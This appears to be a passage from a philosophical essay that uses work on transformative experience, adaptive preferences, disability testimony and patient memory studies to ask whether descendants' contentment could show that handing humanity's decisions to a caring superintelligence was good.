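Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little outsiders know. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, says that she knew a great deal about parenthood before she had a child. She had sometimes felt parental toward her sister, who is seven years younger. She had also watched a close friend raise a baby, and was surprised by how much she loved the baby. When her own child arrived, it felt much as she had imagined. Harman also distinguishes not knowing which kind of parenthood one will get from not knowing what any kind would be like. A woman who has been depressed before may know what postnatal depression would be like, even if she can't predict whether she will have it.

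Paul replies that looking after other people's children is a different kind of experience from having one's own. She also replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that if Harman did know what parenthood was like, she had already had the relevant experience, so parenthood was not transformative for her. This protects the definition, but it means we can no longer assume that an experience is transformative for everyone without asking what each person has already lived through.

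Amy Kind, another critic, thinks the difference is one of degree. Someone who can imagine babysitting can gradually scale up what they imagine, and some people are better at this than others. Paul accepts that people can train their imaginations but doubts they can get very far. Her example is telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you have seen a graphic film about it.

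Chang would count an experience as truly unknowable only if it consists solely of using a basic capacity that humans have never used. Becoming a vampire might qualify, but having a child does not. She also points out that someone making a choice may need only a rough idea of an experience's value. A childless person may not know exactly what parenthood is like, but she knows it is better than being boiled in oil.

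By Chang's standard, a cared-for life is not very mysterious, since it requires no new human capacity. Almost everyone has spent years in the care of someone more knowledgeable and powerful. Children with good parents fall asleep in the back of the car without knowing the route, and many adults remember the feeling fondly. The comparison is imperfect, because children expect to take charge one day, and nobody knows what it is like to be fifty and not expect that of themselves or anyone else. But childhood still gives people some idea of a cared-for life, so they are not in Mary's position.

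A rough estimate of how good an unfamiliar life would be is sometimes enough to make a rational choice. If the alternative to care were famine or a war of extermination, people could rationally choose care without knowing much about how it would feel. Rachel McKinnon similarly argues that someone whose present life is unbearable can rationally choose gender transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like. The choice is hardest for people who already live fairly well, because small errors in estimating the value of the unfamiliar life could reverse their decision.

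Villiger's (2024) review *Transformative Experience* cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against Paul's claim that transformative choices pose a special problem, although people might predict both poorly. The review also cites work by Carel, Kidd and Pettigrew on serious illnesses, including paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer. Patients consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be with the same condition. Patients may know something that healthy people can't imagine, or they may have adapted, so we can't tell from the gap alone which group to believe.

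### Taking someone else's word for it

Another objection accepts that outsiders can't know what an experience is like, but denies that they need to. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a funfair near Mary's prison with a "Mystery Closet". Entry is free, and the closet gives people an experience that almost none of them have had before. Thousands have gone in, and all say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. People reason the same way when they avoid torture without having experienced it. When testimony is mixed, they can divide their confidence to match. If half of those who eat durian fruit like it and half find it nauseating, Mary can give herself an even chance of liking it.

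Harman has a similar example, a mysterious box that everyone is glad to have opened, but she adds that the people who opened it do not seem deluded and appear to be living more fulfilling lives than before. Their apparent fulfillment matters because it does not depend on what they say. An observer who sees them sleeping well and keeping their friends has some protection against the lobotomy problem.

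Paul concedes that testimony can supply a value that people can't work out for themselves, but she objects that it doesn't help them understand what they are choosing. You can tell a blind man that green will be his favourite colour if he gains his sight, but he still won't know what green looks like. He may want to know, because he will lose some of his skill at finding his way around without sight. Paul thinks that an authentic choice requires this kind of understanding, and that someone who simply does what experts say will make her happiest hasn't considered who she wants to be.

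This complaint may be good advice about how to choose, but it doesn't show that the later verdict is poor evidence. If cared-for people reported that their lives were good, and we had reason to think they were responding to what those lives were like, we should believe them even if we couldn't imagine living that way ourselves. But Harman's second detail is harder to supply. Outside observers could confirm that the descendants were healthy and kept their friends, but the dispute is over whether a life without self-authorship is fulfilling.

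Testimony also has to come from the right people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that people often can't know the probability that applies to them, because they may belong to an exceptional group. Suppose that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who might decline an epidural does not know that she has a fifty per cent chance of a miraculous experience. With a transformative experience, it may be hard to tell which traits put a person in an exceptional group.

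In a cared-for humanity, one such trait is obviously whether a person was born into care. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 950 were born into care and 50 remember life before it. If 98% of the first group and 40% of the second approve of being cared for, overall approval is about 95%. That total alone would mislead a person alive today if she took it to mean that she would almost certainly like the arrangement. She grew up without care, so the 40% is a better guide to her own reaction, while the 98% is a better guide to how her great-grandchildren would feel.

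### Can a whole people be transformed?

Paul's main examples concern one person who makes a choice and lives with the result. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), the notes to a podcast episode with Paul, claims more broadly that technology transforms what people want, both individually and collectively. It also raises the question of how users can give informed consent to a product that alters the preferences their consent would depend on.

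However, a population can change its preferences in a way that a person can't, because its members die and others replace them. Suppose 30% of the first generation approve of being cared for, and nobody in that generation ever changes their mind. Their children grow up with the arrangement, and 95% of them approve. Over a lifetime, approval rises from 30% to 95%, although nobody has learned anything that changed their view. A historian might still describe the rise as humanity discovering the merits of care.

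There may be no moment of choice either. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about life-changing decisions before Paul did, called her 2006 paper *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting*. Drifting, in the everyday sense, is one likely route to a cared-for humanity. Suppose a government lets an AI system schedule hospital appointments, then set hospital budgets, and then decide which hospitals to build. Each step is modest and seems to work. After forty years, elected ministers announce decisions they could not have made, and nobody can name the year in which people stopped governing.

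Villiger reports that Carel and Kidd call personal transformations of this kind cumulative, meaning that many experiences together transform the person, though no single one does. Carel and Kidd also think that many, perhaps most, transformative experiences are forced on people by circumstances or follow from choices made for other reasons. Love is a familiar example of gradual change. No single coffee or dinner with someone transforms a person, but after thirty years of marriage she may want things she could not have imagined wanting.

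Gradual change has advantages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit thought it reasonable to approach a big decision in small steps, such as moving in with someone before marrying them. This makes the break with one's old life less sharp and leaves a way out. A society that delegated decisions slowly could learn from each step, and people who had only partly given up self-authorship could still compare the two ways of living.

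But small steps only help if the person judging them can still judge well and turn back. Someone who moves in with a partner keeps her friends, her job and her memory of living alone. With government, each step may slightly change what people want, so the public that approves the fiftieth step may no longer share the standards of the public that approved the first. People may also lose the skills they would need to turn back. A series of individually sensible decisions could therefore end in an arrangement that the people who made the first one would have voted down.

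### Ignorance on both sides

Only the first generation under a superintelligence's care would have experienced both that care and self-government. Its members would have had a transformative experience in Paul's sense, and their opinion would be worth more than anyone else's. But they would all be dead within about a century, and even before then their memories of self-government might come to reflect their later feelings about it.

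Care would not have transformed people born into it, since they would never have lived any other way. They would know what a cared-for life is like as well as anyone could, so critics should take their word about whether it is boring, frightening or kind. But to prefer it to life in a world that people run, they would need to know the value of living each life, and Paul's argument implies that they would know only one. If the superintelligence offered to hand back control and they refused because they thought self-government would be miserable, they would be making the same mistake as people today who reject care because they think it would feel empty.

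Harman acknowledges that everyone has this problem. Each person has lived only her own life, so any comparison with a life she might have had is lopsided. But Harman thinks people can sometimes compare lives accurately, provided they weigh what is good and bad about each one instead of just reporting that they are glad to be who they are. A mother can do this because she remembers being childless and has childless friends. Someone born into a worldwide system of care would have only history books and her imagination.

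Most people alive today can't claim to know self-authorship very well either, since, as Millidge points out, they have almost no influence on large decisions. A few thousand politicians, officials, executives and campaigners might say they have helped steer humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions holding office as a possible transformative experience. If it is one, most voters don't know what governing is like, and their attachment to it resembles a childless person's belief that parenthood must be wonderful.

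That comparison is a little unfair to voters. If the descendants took back control, most of them would not govern either. They would live in a world where other human beings made the large decisions, where they could complain and vote and occasionally win, and where some disasters would be humanity's own fault. People today may overrate that life, but they know what it is like, and it is the life the descendants would be turning down.

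How much this matters depends on how much of the value of self-authorship lies in experiencing it. Villiger reports that several of Paul's critics think she gives too much weight to what experiences feel like. Bykvist and Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishist" for someone who judges outcomes mainly by how they feel. Antti Kauppinen argues that people should base major life choices on what is objectively valuable and fits their past efforts and commitments. Villiger defends Paul, arguing that an unknown subjective value might always be large enough to outweigh whatever else a person knows.

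This dispute is fairly evenly balanced for parenthood, since so much of the point of having a child is living with one. It is less balanced for self-authorship. Mill worried that people's minds would shrink under a good despot, and an outsider could look for that without sharing their experience. Those who think people are entitled to decide their own future would think so even if deciding felt like nothing in particular. The descendants do have special knowledge, but on these views it answers only part of the question. It matters most to someone who thinks self-authorship is good because of how it feels to live with it, and few of its defenders have said that.

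### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul proposes that people who can't work out which life they would prefer should ask whether they want to find out. Someone can rationally choose to become a parent, or a vampire, because she wants to discover what that life is like and who she will become, whether or not it turns out well. Paul says she can also rationally refuse because she would rather keep the life and the cares she has now. Such a refusal isn't stubborn or confused, even if every expert tells her she would be happier after the change.

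This proposal has found few supporters, and Villiger lists three criticisms of it. First, if unknown subjective values can outweigh everything else, they should also be able to outweigh the value of discovery. Second, it is unclear what sort of value discovery has. If the value lies in how discovering feels, the chooser can't know it in advance. If it doesn't, then on Paul's own principles it can't be enough to settle the matter. Third, the proposal doesn't help someone choosing between two unfamiliar lives, because she would discover something either way.

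The last criticism is a particular problem here. Nobody has lived under the care of a superintelligence, or in a self-governing society that has one available and declines to be ruled by it. The second life might be at least as strange, since citizens would debate a policy for months knowing that a better answer was available on request. Since both lives would be new, curiosity doesn't favour care over self-authorship.

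Relying on discovery alone raises a further problem when a choice affects other people. *Choosing to be changed* objects that it ignores moral reasons and the commitments that make someone who she is. Most people would think a couple irresponsible if they had a baby purely to find out what it was like, because the baby has interests too. Paul agrees that moral values should help to determine who people become. Once she grants this, discovery can only decide between options that are already morally acceptable. For a choice that would bind every later generation, most of the difficulty is in deciding which options are acceptable.

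Discovery would also soon stop justifying the arrangement. The first generation would learn what it is like to go from governing to being cared for, but their grandchildren would have no earlier life to compare with. If the arrangement allowed no return, it would continue for thousands of years after the only people with this reason for choosing it had died.

Paul is most comfortable with choosing something for the sake of discovery when little is at stake. She thinks it is fine to choose an unfamiliar breakfast just to see what it is like, and her *Précis* notes that trying new things is easy when people can undo them. This counts heavily against choosing the no-return version out of curiosity. The on-request version does better, but Paul also warns that people may be able to undo an act without undoing its effect on them. That would be true of a population that could take back control but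 had lost all interest in doing so.

A limited trial would avoid some of these problems. Volunteers in one city might let a superintelligence make their collective decisions for fifteen years, while the rest of the world continued to govern itself. The trial should end automatically rather than when the volunteers ask, because the experience might change whether they would ask. Afterwards, people who had lived both ways could talk to neighbours who had lived only one. But the volunteers would know that humanity as a whole was still running its own affairs, and that they could move to the next city if they were unhappy, so nobody could learn from the trial what life is like when there is no self-governing place to move to.

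Refusing care to stay as we are would also affect other people. When a woman remains childless because she likes her present life, the happiness she gives up is mostly her own. A generation that refused care for the same reason would also be refusing it for its descendants, some of whom might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Those deaths would be avoidable if people could accept the cures and still make the major decisions themselves. If they had to accept both or neither, fondness for their own way of life would be a poor reason to give the people who would die.

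## If people are later glad, does that show the change was good?

A generation that handed humanity's large decisions to a superintelligence might defend this by saying its descendants would be glad. People reason this way about smaller decisions all the time, and they are often right. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) tried to work out when the argument is good.

### Gladness and attachment

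In Harman's easy case, she could spend the evening working on a paper or going to a movie. She realises that if she works she will be glad tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which is different from being in a good mood. The reasoning works here because things will go better if she works, which is both why she should work and why she will be glad she did.

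In her harder case, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, could give him a cochlear implant that would let him understand speech. They have deaf friends whose interests and characters being deaf has strongly shaped, and who don't wish they had been cured. So the parents can predict that if they refuse the implant, both they and Stevie will later be glad they did. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway. She also gives a less disputed case, in which a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love it and won't wish she had waited, but nearly everyone thinks she should wait.

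Harman argues that a woman who became a mother at fourteen can be glad she did without love having clouded her judgement. She can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She can still reasonably prefer that this child exists, because she loves him. She did not have this reason before she conceived, because there was nobody for her to love in this way. She has gained it without learning anything new about which life is better.

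Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse at judging then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will believe a bridge is unsafe, you should stay off it today. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which does not change while you wait, but what it is reasonable to want can change because it depends partly on whom you love.

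The girl will be glad whatever she does, since if she waits she will love the child she has later. This shows that something is wrong with the argument, but it isn't the main problem, because it also suggests that she can't make the wrong choice, and she can. Comparing how glad she would be after each choice doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but once Mary had that child, she would find the thought of the child not existing unbearable. If she stops at four, she will only be mildly satisfied that she was sensible. So if our descendants are very glad that we made a change, that may reflect their attachments more than whether we chose wisely.

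Harman gives several reasons why later gladness may not show that a change was good. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for particular people, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. In a humanity cared for by superintelligence, love and identity would almost certainly play a part. After several generations, the arrangement would have changed where people lived and whom they met, and so which children were born. A descendant who wished her ancestors had kept control would be wishing that she, her children and everyone she knows had never existed. Few people would wish for that, and their reluctance would be reasonable. But most people alive today also owe their existence to old wars and plagues, and nobody counts that in favour of those events.

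An interviewer can avoid much of this problem by asking descendants about the future instead. A descendant can want humanity to take back control next year without wishing that anyone had never existed. But attachment could still affect her answer, because people can be attached to character traits as well as to other people. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness. The army would make her tough and respectful, and she would come to value both qualities, but she doesn't think this is a reason to enlist. People who grew up under a superintelligence's care might similarly prize the traits that care had encouraged, and see their ancestors' love of political argument as a character flaw.

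### Deciding for someone else

For most cared-for people, someone else would have chosen care before they were born. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, examines the version of the argument that parents use when they tell a child "you'll be glad I did it". Harman asked what a person should do, all things considered, whereas Howard asks whether a decision is a permissible way to treat the person it affects.

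Parents often fairly justify a decision by saying that their child will later be glad of it, as with piano lessons. But Howard also tells the story of an old clown from the Fratellini family who explained on French television why good young clowns had become scarce. When he was a child, he said, his father, "bless him", had broken the boy's legs so that he would walk comically. The son's gratitude doesn't make what his father did acceptable.

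Howard also discusses an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers giving a patient shock therapy that will make her abandon one of her philosophical beliefs. Afterwards she will approve of her new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her approval irrelevant. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses it too quickly, because all our values have causes, and the patient may later have good reasons of her own for the new belief. Parents shape their children's values without consent. Howard concludes that a person's future approval can help justify a decision but is never enough alone.

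Her remedy is to predict how the person would feel under each option, and to give no weight to approval that might only be an adjustment to having fewer options. If the father breaks his son's legs, the son may be glad, but the father can't tell whether the son is only making the best of a bad situation. If the father leaves them alone, the son will also be glad, and there is no such doubt, so the father should leave them alone. Howard doesn't share Harman's view that being deaf is worse than being hearing, and she thinks Stevie could reasonably be glad either way. His parents must therefore decide on other grounds, but this doesn't mean that both choices are equally good.

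Howard's method counts against care if people can't get control back, since nobody could rule out that their descendants had merely adjusted. If people today kept control and left care available, their descendants would probably be glad too, and there would be less reason to doubt them. If people could get control back on request, the comparison would be much closer to Stevie's case, and the method would give no clear answer. Self-governing descendants might also approve of their ancestors' refusal, but the method would not count the views of anyone who had died for lack of the superintelligence's cures.

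Howard distinguishes being happy with a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. A child whose father quadruples the college fund by gambling it on slot machines can enjoy the money and still think the bet was outrageous. Descendants could likewise enjoy being cared for and think their ancestors were reckless, because nobody could have been sure that the superintelligence would stay kind. Even if they said they were glad, we would not know whether they endorsed the decision unless someone asked them about it specifically.

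### A preference that was bad to acquire and is good to satisfy

People may already be living with the results of a decision, whether or not it was right. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Terlazzo argues that an adaptive preference can be bad for someone to acquire but good for her to satisfy once she has it.

In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon explains that Terlazzo's earlier work counts a preference as adaptive only if it meets three conditions. The preference must be central to a person's plan of life or sense of self. She must have formed it without enough valuable alternatives that she could realistically imagine taking up. She must also be very unlikely to have it if she reflected carefully in better circumstances. Someone who drinks tea because the shop has run out of coffee does not have an adaptive preference in this sense.

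Terlazzo's example is a would-be lawyer who becomes a mason because she has few options. Suppose she cuts stone for twenty-five years. She learns what it is like to be good at the work, and comes to care about things that would have bored her at eighteen, such as how a wall will weather. This is a transformative experience in Paul's sense, and a lack of options caused it. So a contented person may have adapted to having few options and also know something about her life that outsiders don't. Showing that cared-for people had adapted would not rule out that they had learned something, or vice versa.

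The two judgements about the mason are consistent because they concern different times. In this invented example, the figures measure how good the rest of her life would be for her:

| Her age | As a lawyer | As a mason |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 80 | 60 |
| 45 | 20 | 35 |

At eighteen she would do better to become a lawyer, so losing that option leaves her worse off by 20. At forty-five she does better to remain a mason, because she now loves the work and has no feeling for law. Making her retrain would leave her worse off by another 15 and would not give her back the life she missed. Terlazzo defends such judgements with Peter Railton's theory that a person's good depends on what an ideally informed version of her would want for her.

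The case for leaving the mason alone is weaker if her preference is mutable, meaning that it would readily change if her circumstances did. If she would love law after six months of practice, a difficult six months might be worth it. The case is stronger if her preference is fundamental, meaning that much else she cares about depends on it. If she likes masonry only because the yard is near her house, she could give it up without losing much. But if her friends are masons and she thinks of herself as someone who builds things, losing masonry would damage most of what makes her life good. The reason to help someone live the life she has is strongest when her preference is both fundamental and hard to change.

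A critic may object that adaptation differs from Paul's examples because it responds to frustration instead of value. New parents come to love their child because of what they find when they meet them, whereas the mason stopped wanting to be a lawyer because wanting it hurt, and she would have adapted just as well to plumbing. But Terlazzo's conclusion concerns what is good for the mason now, which depends on what she has come to care about. Frustration may have led her to masonry without being the reason she now stays late to finish a carving.

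Begon tests a preference by asking whether the person can give independent reasons for it. She imagines a woman who gave up on becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her, and who has since spent years in another field. If the woman can now give such reasons, for example that she sees more value in philosophy than in science, Begon no longer counts her preference as adaptive in the sense that makes it a poor guide to her well-being. If she can't, Begon thinks she would be better off giving up the preference. People born into care differ from both women because they would never have wanted control, and so would have had no frustration to escape. The objection therefore doesn't apply to them, though habit may still be the only reason they can give.

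### Believing disabled people

Harman and Terlazzo both assume that one life can be better than another, whatever the person living it thinks. This assumption is most controversial when applied to disability. Many people without disabilities think that becoming disabled would be one of the worst things that could happen to them, but Begon notes growing evidence that disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people rate theirs, and sometimes higher. Social scientists have called this the "disability paradox" since 1999.

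Reynolds, in *Against Intuitive Horribleness*, replies that it is a paradox only if the outsiders' intuition is sound, and he thinks it is not. He objects, among other things, that outsiders imagine an event when they should imagine a life. Philosophers writing about Paul's theory often cite having one's legs amputated without anaesthetic as something anyone can know is terrible without trying it. The operation would be terrible, but we can learn very little from that about what it is like to use a wheelchair ten years later. People today may make a similar mistake about being cared for by superintelligence if they picture the day the last parliament closes rather than an ordinary day sixty years later.

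Another way to dismiss disabled people's reports is to call them adaptive. Elizabeth Barnes has argued against this since *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Nussbaum treats an adaptive preference as a preference for something worse, so anyone who calls a deaf woman's satisfaction adaptive assumes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which the woman denies. Barnes adds that someone could use the same method to dismiss gay people who are happy to be gay, or women who are happy to be women. In her book *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes argues that majorities have a terrible record of judging other people's lives, and that refusing to believe someone because of prejudice against her group is an injustice in itself.

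In *Replies to Commentaries* (2020), Barnes accepts that disability brings limitations, some of them biological, that would remain even in a much fairer society. She compares these with the exhaustion and pain of pregnancy. No amount of maternity leave would remove them, but it does not follow that women's lives are worse than men's overall. She does not extend her view of disability to health, because she thinks it would be wrong to call poor health just as good as vibrant health. So critics and admirers of care might both accept what Barnes says about disability and still disagree about whether lacking self-authorship is more like being deaf or more like being ill.

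Barnes doesn't believe everyone who claims to be content, either. According to Begon, Barnes distrusts a preference that clashes with the rest of a person's life, as when a battered woman says she wants to stay with her husband but lives in constant fear. Begon thinks this test misses too many cases, because a woman who has thoroughly absorbed sexist ideas may feel no conflict. It can also cast doubt on reasonable preferences, since many things worth wanting are stressful. People cared for by a superintelligence would probably pass Barnes's test easily, but a superintelligence that was good at relieving anxiety would also relieve the symptom the test relies on.

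Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, accepts some of disabled people's testimony more readily than the rest. When a woman who has been deaf from birth says she is happy and values being deaf, he thinks we should believe her, because she is describing her own experience. He is less sure when she says that being deaf has not made her worse off, because she has never lived as a hearing person. Marsh likewise feels confident that he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota, but on reflection he doubts that he knows this.

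Marsh has least confidence in the claim that disabled people in general are no worse off than others, partly because disabled people disagree about it. Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes her bones break easily, has written that she hates her disability but not her life. He also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. In it, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers also described a majority of the group as happy.

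Marsh also thinks that Barnes's appeal to past mistakes proves too much. Suppose a hermit has neither the wish nor the capacity for relationships, and says that this is simply a different way to live. Many people would doubt that his life is as good as most, but he too belongs to a minority whom others may misjudge. If Barnes doesn't want to take his word, she needs a reason to treat him differently. Marsh adds that people who call a deaf woman's satisfaction adaptive need not say the same about gay people, because they don't think being gay is worse. That is fair, but it only shows that their views are consistent. They still have nothing to offer the deaf woman except their opinion that being deaf is worse, which she disputes.

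Even so, Marsh ends by recommending more trust in disabled people's reports that they are content. Everyone adapts, and most people think their lives are good despite illness, disappointment and the certainty of losing everyone they love. Anyone who discounts disabled people's contentment because they have adapted should discount their own too. Discounting it also risks wrongly telling people that their lives are bad, which is hurtful and disrespectful.

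Marsh's distinction applies equally to people born into care, who know their own lives but not a self-governing one. Their testimony would also be weaker than disabled people's, because it might lack informed comparisons and public disagreements. Disabled people's testimony includes both, since they live among people without their disabilities and some of them became disabled as adults.

Disabled people who say their lives are good are contradicting a majority that has often refused to listen, whereas contented descendants would be agreeing with everyone around them and with the system that runs their world. Barnes's worry about prejudice applies better to any dissidents among them, because if a few people wanted to take back control, their neighbours might well dismiss the wish as a romantic idea about the past.

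### Returning control to people who don't want it

Suppose self-authorship is better for people, and their ancestors were wrong to give it up. Bringing people to prefer care was then a loss, but it doesn't follow that anyone should force self-authorship on contented descendants, because taking the care away could be another loss. If the superintelligence stopped making decisions, people would have to settle budgets and border disputes they had no wish to think about. Even if it trained them first, they might spend their lives on work that meant nothing to them, like the mason sent to law school at forty-five.

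The size of that second loss would depend on how fundamental their preference was and how easily it could change. Many people today avoid filling in tax forms, but their friendships and self-respect don't depend on avoiding them. If cared-for people felt the same way about government, they could take up governing again with little loss, and some might grow to enjoy it. They would lose much more if their idea of a good life depended on nobody except the superintelligence having power over other people's affairs. They might regard a person who wanted to govern others roughly as we regard a person who wants to own other people.

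Terlazzo's argument fits the first generation best, because its members lived before the change and could have lost something through it. People born under the superintelligence's care never had another preference to lose. For them, the nearest equivalent of the eighteen-year-old is a newborn, whose tastes nobody has shaped yet. A newborn might be better off growing up in a self-governing world, even though the adult she would become under care would be right to want that care to continue.

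This suggests a gentler remedy than forcing control on everyone. The superintelligence could go on caring for the adults and help them bring up children who expect to govern, letting the children make real decisions as they grow older. Contented parents might find it hard to raise children for a life they could not imagine wanting, but some parents already do something similar. Howard notes that nine out of ten deaf children have hearing parents.

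The same reasoning applies to people alive now. If being cared for is the better life, our attachment to self-authorship may be like the mason's attachment to stone, and imposing care on us could still harm us. That would be a reason to let us keep governing ourselves, but it would not by itself justify raising our great-grandchildren to want the same.

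## What do people who have lived on both sides prefer?

People who have known only one way of life can say whether they like it, but not how it compares with another. Those who have lived under an arrangement and then left it can make that comparison, and their judgements are called exit evidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much more informative this evidence could be than the judgements of people who never left.

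Suppose the chances are even that a life cared for by superintelligence is better, on reflection, than a self-governing one. If it is better, a person living it has a 90% chance of being content. If it isn't, she still has an 80% chance, because people get used to most things. Learning that she is content raises the probability that the cared-for life is better from 50% to only about 53%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

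Now suppose she leaves, spends some years in a self-governing society, and then tells an interviewer what she thinks of her old life. She has a 70% chance of approving of it if it was better and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Her approval raises the probability to about 78%:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78

Her disapproval would lower it to about 27%. Approval is rarer among people who leave than contentment is among people who stay, but it is better evidence because it depends much more on which life is better.

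After hearing from one contented person, we would learn little from hearing from more, because the same upbringing and the same superintelligence would have produced the contentment of them all. If each were an independent piece of evidence, forty of them would raise the probability from 50% to about 99%.

The second calculation assumes that leavers' opinions depend on what their old life was like. But they may remember it inaccurately, have been unusual people all along, or have adapted to the new life as thoroughly as they once did to the old one. If leavers disparage almost anything they have left, their chance of approving of the old life might be 25% if it was better and 20% if it wasn't. Their approval would then raise the probability that it was better to only about 56%, hardly more than contentment did.

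### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill argued that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is worth more. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not because they feel they ought to, then that one is more desirable. The judges must be equally capable of enjoying both, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought such judges would choose a life that used their higher faculties, even if it brought more discontent, so he held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool may disagree, but he knows only his own side of the question, and people born into a superintelligence's care would be in the same position.

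Mill anticipated the objection that many people enjoy the higher pleasures when young and later give them up. A student who loved poetry and political argument may care only about money and food by the age of fifty. She has experienced both kinds of pleasure and seems to have chosen the lower.

Mill replied that such people lose the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures before they settle for the lower ones. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" in most people, which hostile influences or mere lack of nourishment can kill. In most young people it dies quickly if their work and company do not keep it alive. The fifty-year-old is therefore no longer a competent judge.

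This reply protects the test from counterexamples, but it seriously weakens the test. Suppose a minister governs for twenty years, moves into a superintelligence's care, and says she never wants to read another budget. If Mill can answer that her capacity for public life must have withered, he can say the same about anyone who prefers care. The remaining judges will then all favour self-government only because he has disqualified everyone who doesn't.

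Abilities and tastes do fade, so the claim may still be true of many people. But it needs evidence other than the preference it is meant to explain. For example, someone could ask the former minister to chair a difficult negotiation. If she did it well, enjoyed it and still wanted to go back to her garden, Mill would have no good reason to dismiss her preference.

The rule that disqualifies the former minister because she can no longer enjoy governing should also disqualify people who have been in charge all their lives and can't enjoy being looked after, like the executive who spends his holiday on the phone. In the lost-skills version, perhaps nobody would qualify. People's preference for care would then not show that care is better, but critics could not use their inexperience as evidence that it is worse.

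### Patients who had a colostomy and then did not

Medicine allows unusually clean comparisons between people who have a condition and people who used to have it. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel through an opening in the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag outside the body. Some colostomies are permanent, but surgeons can later reverse others and restore normal function.

In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 people by post who had had a colostomy, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public online. To measure how bad each group thought life with a colostomy was, they used a time trade-off, which asks how much of their remaining life people would give up to be in normal health. According to Loewenstein and Ubel's *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (2008), colostomy patients imagined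 having ten years left and said how many months they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months out of 120, which gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.85 on a scale where full health scores 1.

Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did. They valued it about as much as members of the public, most of whom had presumably never had one.

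One explanation is that current patients have adapted and former patients see the condition more clearly. The philosopher Nir Eyal takes roughly this view in *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020). He asks why people suddenly think dialysis was so bad once they come off it, if life on it is as good as long-term patients say. If the same happened to people who left a superintelligence's care, we would have reason to doubt the judgment of those who stayed.

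Smith and colleagues suggest instead that former patients misremember. People who no longer have a colostomy may infer what it was like from a general belief that colostomies are awful, which would explain why they agree so closely with people who never had one.

Other research finds this kind of error in some cases but not in others. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compared what women reported at the start of a trial with what they later remembered. On seven of ten measures, the women remembered being worse off than they had reported. Their average score for managing work and daily activities was about 72 out of 100 at the start, but they remembered it as about 41. Yet they remembered their overall quality of life fairly accurately. In *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)*, patients who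 had a hip or knee replacement remembered their earlier health as only slightly worse than they had reported before the operation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, gives two reasons why former patients might underrate life with the condition. They are relieved to be cured, and relief may make them forget how well they had adapted. They also chose the treatment, and people like to think their important decisions were good. Menzel points out that current patients have also lived both with and without the condition, just in a different order, and a later judgement is not automatically better.

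A third explanation is that the two groups had different experiences. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients for six months after surgery that gave them a colostomy or a similar opening from the small bowel. The opening was potentially reversible for 41 of them and permanent for 30. Both groups had similar trouble with symptoms, but only the permanent group grew happier. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 was the best possible life, the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89. The reversible group went from 5.80 to 5.29, a fall too small to distinguish from chance.

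Smith and colleagues think that hope may have kept patients from adapting. People may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they still expect to recover, and thinking about a better future can make the present look worse. The study was small, and only 33 patients could be compared from the first survey to the last. But if the result holds, former patients in the earlier study may have remembered their experience correctly. They had reversible colostomies, so many of them may never have adapted. Their testimony would then be accurate about living with a colostomy they expected to have reversed, but a poor guide to living with a permanent one.

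Like the soldiers in *The American Soldier* who had little chance of promotion, people who could never take back control might be more content than people who could. If we compared the three versions of a cared-for humanity by happiness alone, we might recommend removing the option to leave. And if some people left after years of hoping to, their complaints might tell us little about the lives of neighbours who had never considered leaving.

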